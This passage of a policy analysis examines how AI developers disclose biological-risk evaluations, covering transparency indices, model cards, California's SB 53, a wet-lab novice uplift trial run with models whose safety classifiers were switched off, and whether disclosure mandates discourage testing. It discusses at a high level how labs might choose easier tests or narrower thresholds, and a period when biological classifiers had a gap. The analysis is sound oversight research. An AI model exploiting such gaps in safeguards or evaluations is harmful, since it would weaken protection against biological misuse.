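Companies' reports are a better guide to how much they publish than their promises are. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks on criteria that included the transparency of evaluation results.

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 77% | Anthropic |
| 64% | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| 43% | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Cohere |
| 21% | Meta, Amazon, xAI, G42 |
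| 0% | Magic, Naver |

Sharing results with the right people made up 85% of this score. The other 15% was for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, which no company had done. OpenAI received less credit than Anthropic partly because it had not promised to alert anyone if a model reached Critical.

Google DeepMind published its results without having committed to do so. xAI had committed to sharing results, but then released a model without a card. People could also reasonably disagree about whether a vague clause deserves a score of 25% or 50%, though Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for every score.

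A broader measure appears to show a decline in transparency. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which also covers training data, computing power and the effects of a model after release, the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* explains that the indicators changed, so part of the fall may be because the new ones are harder to satisfy. The 2025 edition also assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

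The index does not cover biology separately, but its findings on risk testing match those from the STREAM study. Companies tend to disclose their evaluations but say much less about their methods and outsiders' involvement. Stanford HAI concluded that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it.

### Who publishes biological results now

The most recent comparison across companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It covers nine developers, with evidence up to June 3, 2026.

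| Developer and model | Published judgment on biology | Pages on biological and chemical tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Hard to be confident about CB-1, so strong safeguards apply; below CB-2 | 11 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | High, below Critical | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below the early-warning level | 1, plus 4 in an earlier report on Gemini 3 Pro |
| Meta, Muse Spark | "High risk" without safeguards, "moderate or lower" with them | 19 |
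| xAI, Grok 4.1 | No class assigned | 2, shared with cybersecurity |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None | No details of any evaluation |
| DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max, Mistral Large 3 | None | None |

A panel of seven experts graded the companies' risk assessment as a whole. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-, and the other four failed. The Future of Life Institute relied mainly on public documents, so it can't distinguish a company that didn't test from one that tested but didn't publish the results.

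Three of the four developers that published nothing useful on biology are Chinese, and China's rules give them little reason to publish more. China has no binding national rule that explicitly covers the risks of frontier AI. A draft standard from Shanghai lists help with biological weapons among the dangerous abilities of large models, but its specific testing requirement covers only cyberattacks. Chinese law does require security assessments before some services launch, so officials may know more than the public.

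National rules don't fully explain how much labs publish, because Mistral is French and published no more than its Chinese rivals. Commercial incentives probably matter too. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, but presented this as evidence of the model's ability, not as part of a risk assessment. Customers may want a model that finds bugs, but few would pay more for one that scores well on virology.

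Missing reports matter most when a developer lets people download a model's weights, as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral often do. McCaslin and colleagues consider reporting especially important for such models because their release often can't be reversed. The public has the least information about some of these models, which are among the hardest to control.

More developers have documented their models since June. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a collection of 28 cards from nine companies, includes cards for xAI's Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both from August 2026, and for Kimi K3, a July model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A model card need not cover biology, so these cards don't show that the companies have started to publish biological results. OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to publish them with their flagship releases, including GPT-6.2 and Mythos 5.1.

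Outside evaluators add to what the labs disclose. SecureBio published a report on GPT-5.5 independently of OpenAI and plans to publish others when it thinks they are needed for transparency.

### Late and missing reports

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card. A short card followed about three weeks later. The fuller report that Reed and colleagues assessed is dated June 27, 94 days after the first release.

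Google treated the early version as experimental, although the public could already use it. A company that promises to publish when it formally launches a model can delay publication for months by calling a public release experimental. SB 53 would leave less room for such a delay, though Google might still have argued that people had access mainly for testing.

In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. The draft of its safety framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's cybersecurity results exceeded them. Stelling and colleagues point out that the final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out. xAI's model card for Grok 4, dated August 20, includes results from biology tests. The card for Grok 4.1, dated November 17, 2025, also reports biology results but doesn't assign the model to a risk class.

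Other companies had no reports due because they had not published a safety framework. Six signatories of the 2024 Seoul commitments, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had published none when Stelling and colleagues made their assessment. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published one either, and had not signed the commitments.

These cases show that voluntary disclosure can fail at companies with the money and staff to publish reports. They don't show that Google or xAI was hiding an alarming biological result, but readers couldn't rule that out while the reports were missing.

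### Before and after SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and several companies have since published more about biology than they did in spring 2025. The changes differ enough between companies that a single cause is unlikely.

Much of the change in OpenAI's reports reflects its models becoming more capable. Its 2025 report on o3 already included tests on virology, laboratory protocols and practical know-how. The GPT-5.5 system card kept versions of these tests and added tasks such as designing proteins that bind to a target and DNA sequences that bind to regulatory proteins. OpenAI needed harder tests because it was already treating its models as having High capability and had to judge whether they were approaching the Critical level.

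Anthropic has disclosed more about some kinds of biological testing over time and less about others. Its 2025 report on Claude 4 described a controlled uplift trial, which measured how much AI helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. The Opus 4.7 card covers red-teaming by nine biologists and two chemists, evasion of DNA screening, and biological design tasks. The Future of Life Institute found no uplift trial for any of the flagship models it examined in 2026, although Google's documents included preliminary results from an outside laboratory study.

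Most of Anthropic's 2026 models appear to fall below the computation threshold in California's SB 53, so the law probably didn't require the biological results Anthropic published for them. Even for covered models, Anthropic and OpenAI publish much more than the summaries the law requires. SB 53 is therefore a poor explanation for most of the detail in their system cards.

Google's reporting improved before the law took effect. Most of the biological detail for Gemini 3.1 Pro is in the November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro. That report covers a wider range of evidence than the one on Gemini 2.5 Pro, including red-teaming at each stage of an attack and a comparison with what people could find on the web. Google would still lose points under STREAM's single-document rule because readers of the Gemini 3.1 Pro card have to look up the older report.

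Of the labs, Meta is the most likely to have disclosed more because of the law. Its score on the general transparency index fell from 60 to 31 in 2025, but by June 2026 it had published 19 pages on chemical and biological tests of Muse Spark and disclosed that the model would be "high risk" without safeguards. The EU Code is a less likely cause, because Meta didn't sign it and the fullest reports under it go to officials. However, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers also noticed that Meta's attitude to risk changed after a leadership reshuffle, and that change could explain the improvement just as well.

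xAI was already reporting biological results in August 2025, before California enacted SB 53 that September. Criticism over the missing Grok 4 card, or the safety chapter of the EU Code, which xAI had signed, is a likelier cause than the law.

Labs have become more open in some areas that the law doesn't cover. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model, includes the wording of prompts from its chemical and biological tests. One tells the model to act as a highly skilled biologist helping a colleague with complex tasks. All three spring 2025 reports lacked full details of elicitation, and SB 53 doesn't require them. STREAM, published in August 2025, may have encouraged some companies to include more.

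At most, the record suggests that SB 53 may have helped bring Meta closer to what the leading labs were already doing. It doesn't show that the law made those labs more open. A mandate could still benefit the public if it keeps the leading labs from publishing less when a result is embarrassing, but comparing years without embarrassing results can't measure that.

### What would settle the question

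Researchers could use STREAM, extended to cover red-teaming and uplift studies, to score every major biological report from 2024 to 2027. The scorers should work from copies with company names and dates removed. The scores would show whether reporting had improved, but not why.

To isolate the law's effect, researchers would need to compare models that SB 53 covers with similar models that it doesn't. Suppose reports on covered models went from meeting 9 criteria to meeting 14, while reports on exempt models went from 9 to 12. Reports on covered models would probably have improved by three criteria anyway, so the law could account for about two of the five.

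Comparing model cards for models above and below 10^26 operations would require labs to disclose which models exceed that threshold, and they rarely do. The comparison could also understate SB 53's effect if a lab wrote one template to comply with the law and then used it for all its models. Interviews with the people who write the cards would help, especially if they could point to passages they added on legal advice.

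One clause of the act should have a recognizable effect on what labs publish. It requires large developers to state how much outside evaluators took part in their assessments, and a company that used none would have little reason to volunteer that. If companies commonly reported using no outside evaluators only after January 2026, and only for covered models, the law would be the most likely reason. Disclosures can be compared again before and after January 2027, when New York's RAISE Act takes effect.

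## Does a published classification show how dangerous a model is?

A model's published class indicates how dangerous the model is only if the tests behind the class track what someone could do with the model. People who want labs to publish the class and people who fear that it would guide attackers both assume that it indicates danger. Researchers have only recently begun to check this with people in a real laboratory, and the largest public trial produced very different results from the benchmarks.

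### What a high score can no longer tell

Benchmarks were most useful while models did badly on them. If a model knew less virology than a virologist, a lab could argue that it would not replace one. In a February essay published by METR (2026), a researcher who had helped run the trial wrote that companies could until recently point to benchmark scores to help rule out risks, but that models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. When SecureBio tested a later pre-release model on its fixed question sets, the model exceeded every expert score.

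These tests still leave room for higher scores, since GPT-6.2 Astra gets about 61% of the Virology Capabilities Test right. But experts get only about 22% right, and nobody has established what a rise from 58% to 61% would mean for an attacker. A low score can still show that a model is weak, but a high score does little to show whether a model is dangerous or merely useful.

Longer tasks that a model must plan and carry out with software tools leave more room for models to differ. The same pre-release model did well on one set of these tasks, but no better than other frontier models, and SecureBio considered these results less conclusive. The tasks are also done on a computer, whereas an attacker would have to work with cells and liquids. Much of that work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills people learn by practice and struggle to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells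 are healthy.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models could make up for that lack of skill. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

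The models were the best available at the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. All participants had four hours of training in using such models. In the laboratory, staff told them what to achieve but gave no instruction except on safety.

Of the trial's five tasks, the three core ones were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they stood in for rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

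Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Other measures favored the model group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also finished that task about six days sooner. Across the last four tasks, a larger share of the model group completed 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that models made success in a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. Their 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so models could reduce the chance of success by about a quarter or more than double it.

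This is weak evidence that the models gave no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had a 36% chance of detecting it.

The study's conditions were also easier than those of a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks and could not work on the problem at home. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

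The result still surprised people who study the subject. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict it. The median guess was that 12% would succeed without models and 27% with them. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. They may know the work too well to remember how hard it is for a beginner, although only 17 of them took part.

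### The same generation of models on a screen

On computer-based tasks, models from the same period helped novices a great deal. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and coding problems from eight benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with a few hours and a choice of chatbots scored 27.7%, while those without models scored 5.1%. Expert virologists, who could use the internet but no AI, had earlier scored 22.2%.

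| | Laboratory trial | Screen-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Time | Eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Result without models | 6.6% completed the core tasks | About 5% accuracy |
| Result with models | 5.2% completed the core tasks | Over 17% accuracy |
| Estimated effect of models | 0.79 times the success rate (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) | 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer (2.63 to 6.87) |

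Novices did not get the models' full ability even in work done on a screen, before any laboratory work. On a molecular biology test in the screen-based study, models working alone scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%. The novices did not always know which answer to trust. A lab that bases a classification on what its model scores alone is therefore measuring ability that a beginner may be unable to use.

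Further problems limited how much models helped people in the laboratory trial. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies for the DNA-assembly task. Two in five participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph of their work, though the models could have examined one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show how to hold and move things.

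The one exception in the screen-based study was a long virology design task. Zhang and colleagues gave all the novices the key scientific paper, and those with models did no better than those without. This suggests that models had mainly been helping people find the right information, although an error in the instructions and some refusals by the models make the result less reliable.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), RAND researchers Brent and McKelvey argue, by contrast, that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, or hands-on skill, as a barrier and so create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive.

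The example shows that a determined person can sometimes manage difficult practical work, which an average from 153 paid volunteers would not reveal. But it involved chemistry rather than virology, and we can infer little from one success about how many others failed. The trial is better evidence about typical novices, though an attacker might be unusually patient or talented. Such people clearly exist, since nine participants completed the core tasks, five of them without AI.

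### Ratios and percentage points

Even a well-run trial can leave opposite impressions, depending on how a lab reports it. Suppose 2% of novices complete a task without a model and 5% complete it with one. The lab could accurately report either that the model makes success 2.5 times as likely, or that it adds three percentage points and 95% of novices still fail.

In their summary of the screen-based study, Zhang and colleagues write that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", but that figure is an odds ratio. Odds are successes divided by failures, so they grow faster than the success rate.

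| Way of reporting the result | Invented trial (2% to 5%) | Screen-based study (about 5% to 17%) |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio | 2.6 | 4.16 |
| Ratio of success rates | 2.5 | About 3.4 |
| Gain in percentage points | 3 | About 12 |
| Failures with a model | 95% | About 83% |

Which figure matters more depends on how many people try. In the invented trial, a gain of three percentage points means 30 more successes among 1,000 people, but an average of only 0.3 more among ten. That smaller increase would still be alarming if success meant a working weapon, but it might not be if success meant finishing one early step.

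The labs' thresholds do not settle this, because neither states a number. Anthropic's CB-1 refers to "significantly" helping people, and OpenAI's High refers to "meaningful" help. The invented model would cross the threshold at a lab that counted any doubling as significant, but not at one that required a gain of ten percentage points. Readers can judge for themselves only if the lab gives both groups' success rates, so a common format like the one GovAI proposes would be valuable.

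### What newer models have added

Models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, so the laboratory trial is already out of date. Most of the newer evidence is about skilled people using models, or models working alone.

OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a standard procedure for copying DNA. Over several rounds of laboratory experiments, the model introduced a new mechanism. Most of the novices in the trial failed at this general kind of work, including those in the group with AI models, which had GPT-5 for the last two weeks. This suggests that specialists who can test a model's ideas and discard the bad ones may get far more out of it than novices do. The experiment does not measure uplift, however, because nobody attempted the same improvement without the model.

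Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a study of 33 people in which biologists with doctorate-level training wrote laboratory plans, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Those with models scored 0.64 and the others 0.37, but no plan was fully workable. The study measured only planning, so it doesn't show how much of that advantage would carry over to laboratory work.

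For GPT-6.2, OpenAI used one set of biological tests to judge whether the models had reached High and another to judge whether they had reached Critical, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). It also ran additional tests for information. Passages that Turner reproduces from the card describe three new exploratory ones:

- **Bio-Probe** uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model receives a hypothesis and some context, and estimates how likely the experiment was to support it.
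- **EUREKA-Bench** asks the model to invent methods for making predictions in computational biology. OpenAI grades the method's accuracy and its novelty separately.
- **A simulated laboratory**, built by the company Sequitur Research, asks the model to plan and run several weeks of work on three harmless organisms, including recovering from its own mistakes.

These tests come closer than exam questions to the abilities that matter for the upper class. But OpenAI acknowledges that it has not yet set a threshold for concerning results in the simulated laboratory, so even an excellent result could not by itself move the model into another class.

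A simulation also cannot test hands-on skill, such as keeping cells free of contamination. This limitation matters a lot if the threat is a beginner doing lab work by hand, but less if it is a model controlling automated equipment, which is one of the ways to reach OpenAI's Critical level.

SecureBio saw no clear overall gain from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, but many small gains since mid-2025 could add up to a large one. No public trial as large as the 2025 one has yet tested novices using 2026 models in a laboratory. The newer results make it unsafe to assume that the old finding still holds, but they don't show what is true now.

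The misuse that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 also raises doubts about testing novices at all. It involved scientific researchers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*. The lower classes at Anthropic and OpenAI concern people with basic training, so a model could stay in the same class while becoming much more useful to such researchers.

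### Classes that record doubt

When evidence is this ambiguous, labs often assign a class as a precaution. Anthropic applied stronger protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that its most advanced model would help people with basic scientific backgrounds, as its safety testers later explained. In a 2025 system card, OpenAI treated a model as High even though it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, according to a copy kept by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents.

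OpenAI has also applied the High label to GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training in biology. In the model's card, OpenAI writes that its biological and chemical tests "met our threshold for High capability". The label therefore covers both models that reached the threshold in tests and models for which OpenAI could not rule out High capability.

The same classification also covers a wide range of ability, so a reader who knows only a model's class cannot distinguish it from others in that class. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High for biology in July 2026, although they were its flagship, a cheaper alternative, and its fastest and least expensive model.

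Precaution is sensible when the possible harm is this large. It becomes a problem when readers mistake the classification for a measurement, or when the uncertainty is never resolved. More than 15 months after Opus 4, Anthropic was still writing that the much stronger Mythos 5.1 "may cross" its threshold for helping people who have basic training.

OpenAI resolved a similar doubt about hacking much faster. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in its unreleased model, Astra. By September it had much firmer evidence, described in *Path to Astra*. The model scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had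 reported.

Labs cannot test biological risk this directly, because no lab can have volunteers make a weapon. They must use harmless substitutes and argue about how closely these resemble the real task.

A model's class also leaves out its safeguards, which affect the danger as much as its ability does. According to a news story carried by Webull, Anthropic rated the risks from both known and novel biological and chemical weapons as low in its August 2026 risk report, while treating its leading models as CB-1. It expressed substantial uncertainty about the risks from novel weapons. The eleven-month gap in its biological classifiers, reported by The Next Web, made misuse easier without changing any model's class.

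### Thresholds that move

A lab can change a model's class by rewriting the definition, although a change of class ought to mean that the model has changed. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced its simple statements of several thresholds with more detailed ones. As Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the new threshold for novel biological weapons depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, and leaves out other ways it might help.

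The narrower wording helps testers see which barrier to examine. But under the new definition, a model that lets existing experts work much faster or try many more designs, without replacing any of them, could remain below CB-2. Anthropic's reviewers reported something similar a few weeks later, finding that Mythos 5.1 saved experts meaningful time but rarely offered new ideas.

Anthropic disclosed the change in wording, and there is no public evidence that it made the change to keep a particular model in the lower class. But "below CB-2" in September does not mean quite the same thing as "below the novel-weapons threshold" did in February, which makes the two classifications harder for readers to compare. A lab could address this by reporting its first result after a revision under both the old and the new definitions. This would take little extra work, since the tests would be the same.

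Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, so a model could reach High by being much better than a 2021 search engine, even if it added little to what other AI models now offer. Google DeepMind's definition is based on expected harm. Two labs could therefore report different classes for equally capable models while each applied its own rules correctly.

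### Whether to publish a weak measure

Opponents of a mandate can therefore argue that the law would give an unreliable label official standing. Legislators might base rules on it, and journalists might use it to rank companies. A lab that admitted it could not rule out a danger would get the same headlines as a lab that had found one, which would punish caution. A reassuring classification could do more harm, because health officials might relax on the basis of a few reviewers' judgment.

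Supporters reply that outsiders cannot correct a measure they have never seen, and they have good examples. Reed and colleagues added the expert scores that Google had left out, which showed how well Gemini 2.5 Pro had done. Mowshowitz could notice the narrower threshold because Anthropic had published both versions. In a second survey by Parry and colleagues, 26 of the 65 forecasters who responded lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak after learning the results of the laboratory trial, while nine raised them.

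Supporters have the stronger argument, but it supports publishing more than the classification alone. In each example, outsiders relied on scores, definitions or full trial results to make corrections they could not have made from the label "High" or "CB-1" alone. If a law required only the classification, the opponents' objection would be largely right.

A lab could prevent the worst misreadings by publishing a few extra facts, none of which would tell an attacker how to do anything. It could state which version of the threshold it applied, and whether the model met that threshold or the lab could not rule it out. If it ran a trial with people, it could give the success rates of both groups.

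### What would settle it

The most useful experiment would test the classes by repeating the 2025 trial with three groups: one with only the internet, one with a model below the lower threshold, and one with a model that its developer rates High. If people with the High model succeeded clearly more often than people with the weaker one, the class would reflect a real difference in how much the models help novices. If the two groups did equally well in a trial large enough to find a difference, the public could learn little from the class about what novices can do.

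The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. At the success rates seen in 2025, each group would need a little over 300 people for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, about four times as many as before. Researchers could use fewer people if they gave them more time, so that more of them finished, or if they used progress through the steps as the main measure.

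The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, according to the essay METR published, compared with an estimated $400,000 for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Most of the cost was fixed. Finding people who could run the trial was harder, since a team of four had worked on it for more than a year. Four new frontier models appeared during that work, so no lab could run such a trial before every release. The essay proposes a shared trial about every six months, which AI companies could fund jointly, to check whether the quicker benchmarks are still informative. That schedule suits models whose developers can tighten the safeguards later, but the trial would come too late for a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

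Forecasters have already said how they would interpret a repeat of the study. They expected about 7% of novices with models to complete the core tasks in 2026. If 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, their median estimate of the annual chance of a large human-caused outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. Recording these judgments in advance makes it harder for either side to dismiss a result it dislikes.

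Trials for the upper classes need teams of experts instead of novices. Experts are harder to recruit, and researchers have no agreed way to score success at something nobody has done before. The task would have to be harmless but still resemble designing a novel agent. Researchers could give teams a difficult but benign problem, such as redesigning a gene-therapy virus, with and without the model, and then test their designs in the laboratory. If the model let a team without the relevant specialist match a team that had one, Anthropic would have direct evidence on whether the model belongs in CB-2.

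## Would a duty to disclose lead labs to test less?

A disclosure law covers only the results a lab has. If a lab must reveal a bad result, it may prefer not to run the test, and the public could know less than it did before the law. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in consumer products.

### When silence counts as bad news

The oldest argument in this literature suggests that no law is necessary. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling boxes that may each contain up to 100 apples. The seller may not lie but can say as little as it likes. If the label is blank, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have advertised "at least three". If the label reads "at least six", they conclude that there are exactly six. The seller gains nothing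 by being vague, so it states the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, similarly finds that buyers assume any information a salesman withholds is unfavorable.

If this applied to AI, buyers would assume the worst about any lab that published no biological results, and every lab with something better to report would publish. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral had published nothing on biology for their flagship models by June 2026, and they still had customers.

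Grossman assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell. But an AI lab knows how much its model helps novices only if it has run the study. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) let firms choose whether to pay to learn how risky their products are, which costs some firms more than others. When a firm says nothing, buyers can't tell whether it got bad news or never looked, so a firm with bad news can conceal it by staying silent.

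Polinsky and Shavell conclude that firms gather more information when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about results they dislike. Under a mandate, firms gather less information but share all of it. Either rule can be better for society, and Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that determines which.

### A worked example

Suppose buyers pay 100 for a model they know is low-risk, 40 for one they know is high-risk, and 70 for one they know is untested. The two risk levels are equally likely, and a test costs 5.

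| Rule | What silence tells buyers | What the lab does | Lab's expected income | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is voluntary, and buyers can't see whether a lab tested | The model is high-risk | Tests | 65 | Every model's risk level |
| Labs must disclose the result of any test they run | The model is untested | Skips the test | 70 | Nothing |
| Labs must test and disclose | Silence is illegal | Tests | 65 | Every model's risk level |

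Under the voluntary rule, a lab that tests is equally likely to earn 100 or 40, so it earns 70 on average, or 65 after paying for the test. A lab that doesn't test has no result to show, so buyers assume its model is high-risk and pay 40.

All the labs would be better off if none of them tested and each earned 70. But if buyers paid 70 to a lab that published no result, a lab could test in secret, then publish a good result and earn 100, or hide a bad one and still earn 70. It would average 80 after costs, so some lab would test.

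A duty to disclose removes that temptation. If buyers trust labs to obey the law, they will conclude that a silent lab ran no test. The lab compares 70 without a test to 65 with one, so it skips the test. Adding a duty to test restores the information. Polinsky and Shavell likewise argue that a government that could perfectly regulate testing should also require disclosure.

The example makes the voluntary rule look better than it is, because it assumes that every lab can afford the test. Suppose half of them can't. The silent labs now include two untested ones for every one that is hiding a bad result, so buyers pay 60 for a model from a silent lab. A quarter of all labs know that their models are high-risk and sell them at that price anyway. The public learns only of good results and can't tell which silent labs are hiding bad ones.

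Disclosing unfavorable results matters more for biology than for most products. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms test more under a voluntary rule, and this benefits society because they publish a larger number of favorable results. Buyers can use those results, but a health agency preparing for an outbreak mainly needs the unfavorable ones.

The example also overstates the harm from a mandate, because the lab in it has no use for the result except to affect the price. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms still do some testing under a mandate because knowing the risk helps them set prices. We should therefore expect a mandate to reduce testing but not eliminate it.

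### How well AI labs fit the model

Buyers may not pay less for a biologically capable model. OpenAI gave extra biology training to GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which it rates High, and a drug company might pay more for that ability. If buyers paid 70 whatever the model's class, a disclosure duty would not affect testing through the price.

A lab also has audiences that want different things. Bond and Zeng (2018) argue that silence can be the safest choice for a firm that is unsure what its audience prefers. They also cite a study in which the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings, while slightly lower-rated ones disclosed theirs to stand out from those below them. A lab that sells to drug companies and worries about regulators could reasonably stay silent about an excellent virology score.

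The buyers in Polinsky and Shavell's model also worry about harm to themselves, but most victims of an engineered outbreak would not be the lab's customers. Customers therefore have little reason to avoid a lab that discloses nothing, which weakens the argument for relying on voluntary disclosure. The argument is weaker still if some customers are inattentive. According to *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, even a small share of naively optimistic buyers reduces firms' incentive to disclose. If every buyer in the worked example assumed an untested model was low-risk and paid 100 for it, no lab would test unless the law required it.

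A bad test result causes problems for an AI lab mostly through regulators, journalists, investors and the lab's own safety framework. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical capability level, even if the result stays private. The company therefore has some reason to avoid that finding whatever the disclosure rules are. A duty to publish would add bad publicity to the safeguards it has already committed to.

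Competition can also discourage disclosure. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a lab that has found a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning lets defenders prepare, but it also suggests that the lab has made progress, so a competitor may speed up its own research. The most advanced labs have the most to lose from this and stay silent more often. In one numerical example, 18% of advanced labs with a dangerous finding issue a warning, compared with 28% of other labs with such a finding, and the competitor speeds up after 61% of warnings.

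Ding's model gives opponents of compulsory publication a good argument. In it, a lab that would suffer from an accident and gets no outside reward for warning others does so only when the benefit to defenders outweighs the danger of a faster race. Compulsion would make the lab warn even when the danger is greater. With Ding's numbers, the competitor would speed up after every compulsory warning, adding four percentage points to the risk of an accident, while the defenders' response would remove only three.

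In the illustration, adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings cuts the share of public warnings that the competitor responds to from 61% to about 8%. This supports giving full results to officials. But Ding deliberately leaves out direct reports of capability, and real system cards include many of them. A competitor that can already read a model's benchmark scores learns little more about the lab's progress from a "High" rating.

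Labs also test for their own reasons, such as to choose safeguards, reassure staff and avoid learning about a danger from an attacker. In the worked example, a lab tests despite the disclosure duty if these reasons make the result worth more than 5 to it. Cost rarely stops the largest companies from testing. The 2025 laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, about 0.004% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion. Delay and the fear of a bad result probably deter them more.

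How much a lab knows before it tests also matters. In *Optimal Disclosure Mandate in Supply Chains*, Wong, Yang and Zhukov (2024) study a firm that can investigate its supplier's social and environmental record. They find that the market learns most when the firm can investigate in secret and choose what to disclose, unless the firm already knows the record, in which case an open investigation with mandatory disclosure works better.

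AI labs can usually tell from routine benchmarks whether a model is good at biology, but they can't know how much it helps novices in a laboratory without running a trial, called an uplift study. A disclosure duty is therefore unlikely to stop labs from running cheap benchmarks. It is more likely to discourage uplift studies, which are slow, have uncertain results and are the most informative for the public.

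### Vague promises and easy tests

SB 53 requires a large developer to summarize the assessments it carries out under its own framework, so a lab can reduce what it has to report by promising less testing. Suppose one lab's framework promises an uplift trial before every major release and states the success rate that would put the model in a higher class. Another lab's framework promises only to "assess biological risk using appropriate methods". The first lab must summarize its trial and could be fined for skipping it, while the second could comply by running a few benchmark questions.

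The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex gives company lawyers another reason to prefer the second wording, because the accusation was based on a fairly specific promise in OpenAI's framework.

California's SB 53 limits how vague a framework can be, because the company must explain its thresholds and publicly justify any material change. Outsiders can also compare versions to see whether a company has dropped a commitment. xAI dropped specific thresholds between its draft and final frameworks in 2025, but it did so before SB 53 was enacted, so the law probably wasn't the reason.

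No public evidence shows that a lab has canceled a biological test because of a disclosure law. OpenAI added three exploratory tests for GPT-6.2 after SB 53 took effect. The Future of Life Institute found no uplift trial for any of the flagship models it examined in 2026, which is what we would expect if disclosure duties discouraged testing. But Anthropic gives a reason for skipping such trials that is unrelated to disclosure, which is that they are expensive and often wouldn't change its assessment.

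A duty to test doesn't solve the problem if labs can choose an easy test. In the worked example, a weak test might clear every low-risk model and half of the high-risk ones. Buyers who know this pay 80 for a model that passes, because a third of those models are high-risk. A lab using the weak test passes three times in four and expects 65 after costs. A lab using a strict test passes only half the time and expects 55 if buyers can't tell the tests apart. The strict test leaves a lab 10 worse off, so labs have a reason to choose the weak one.

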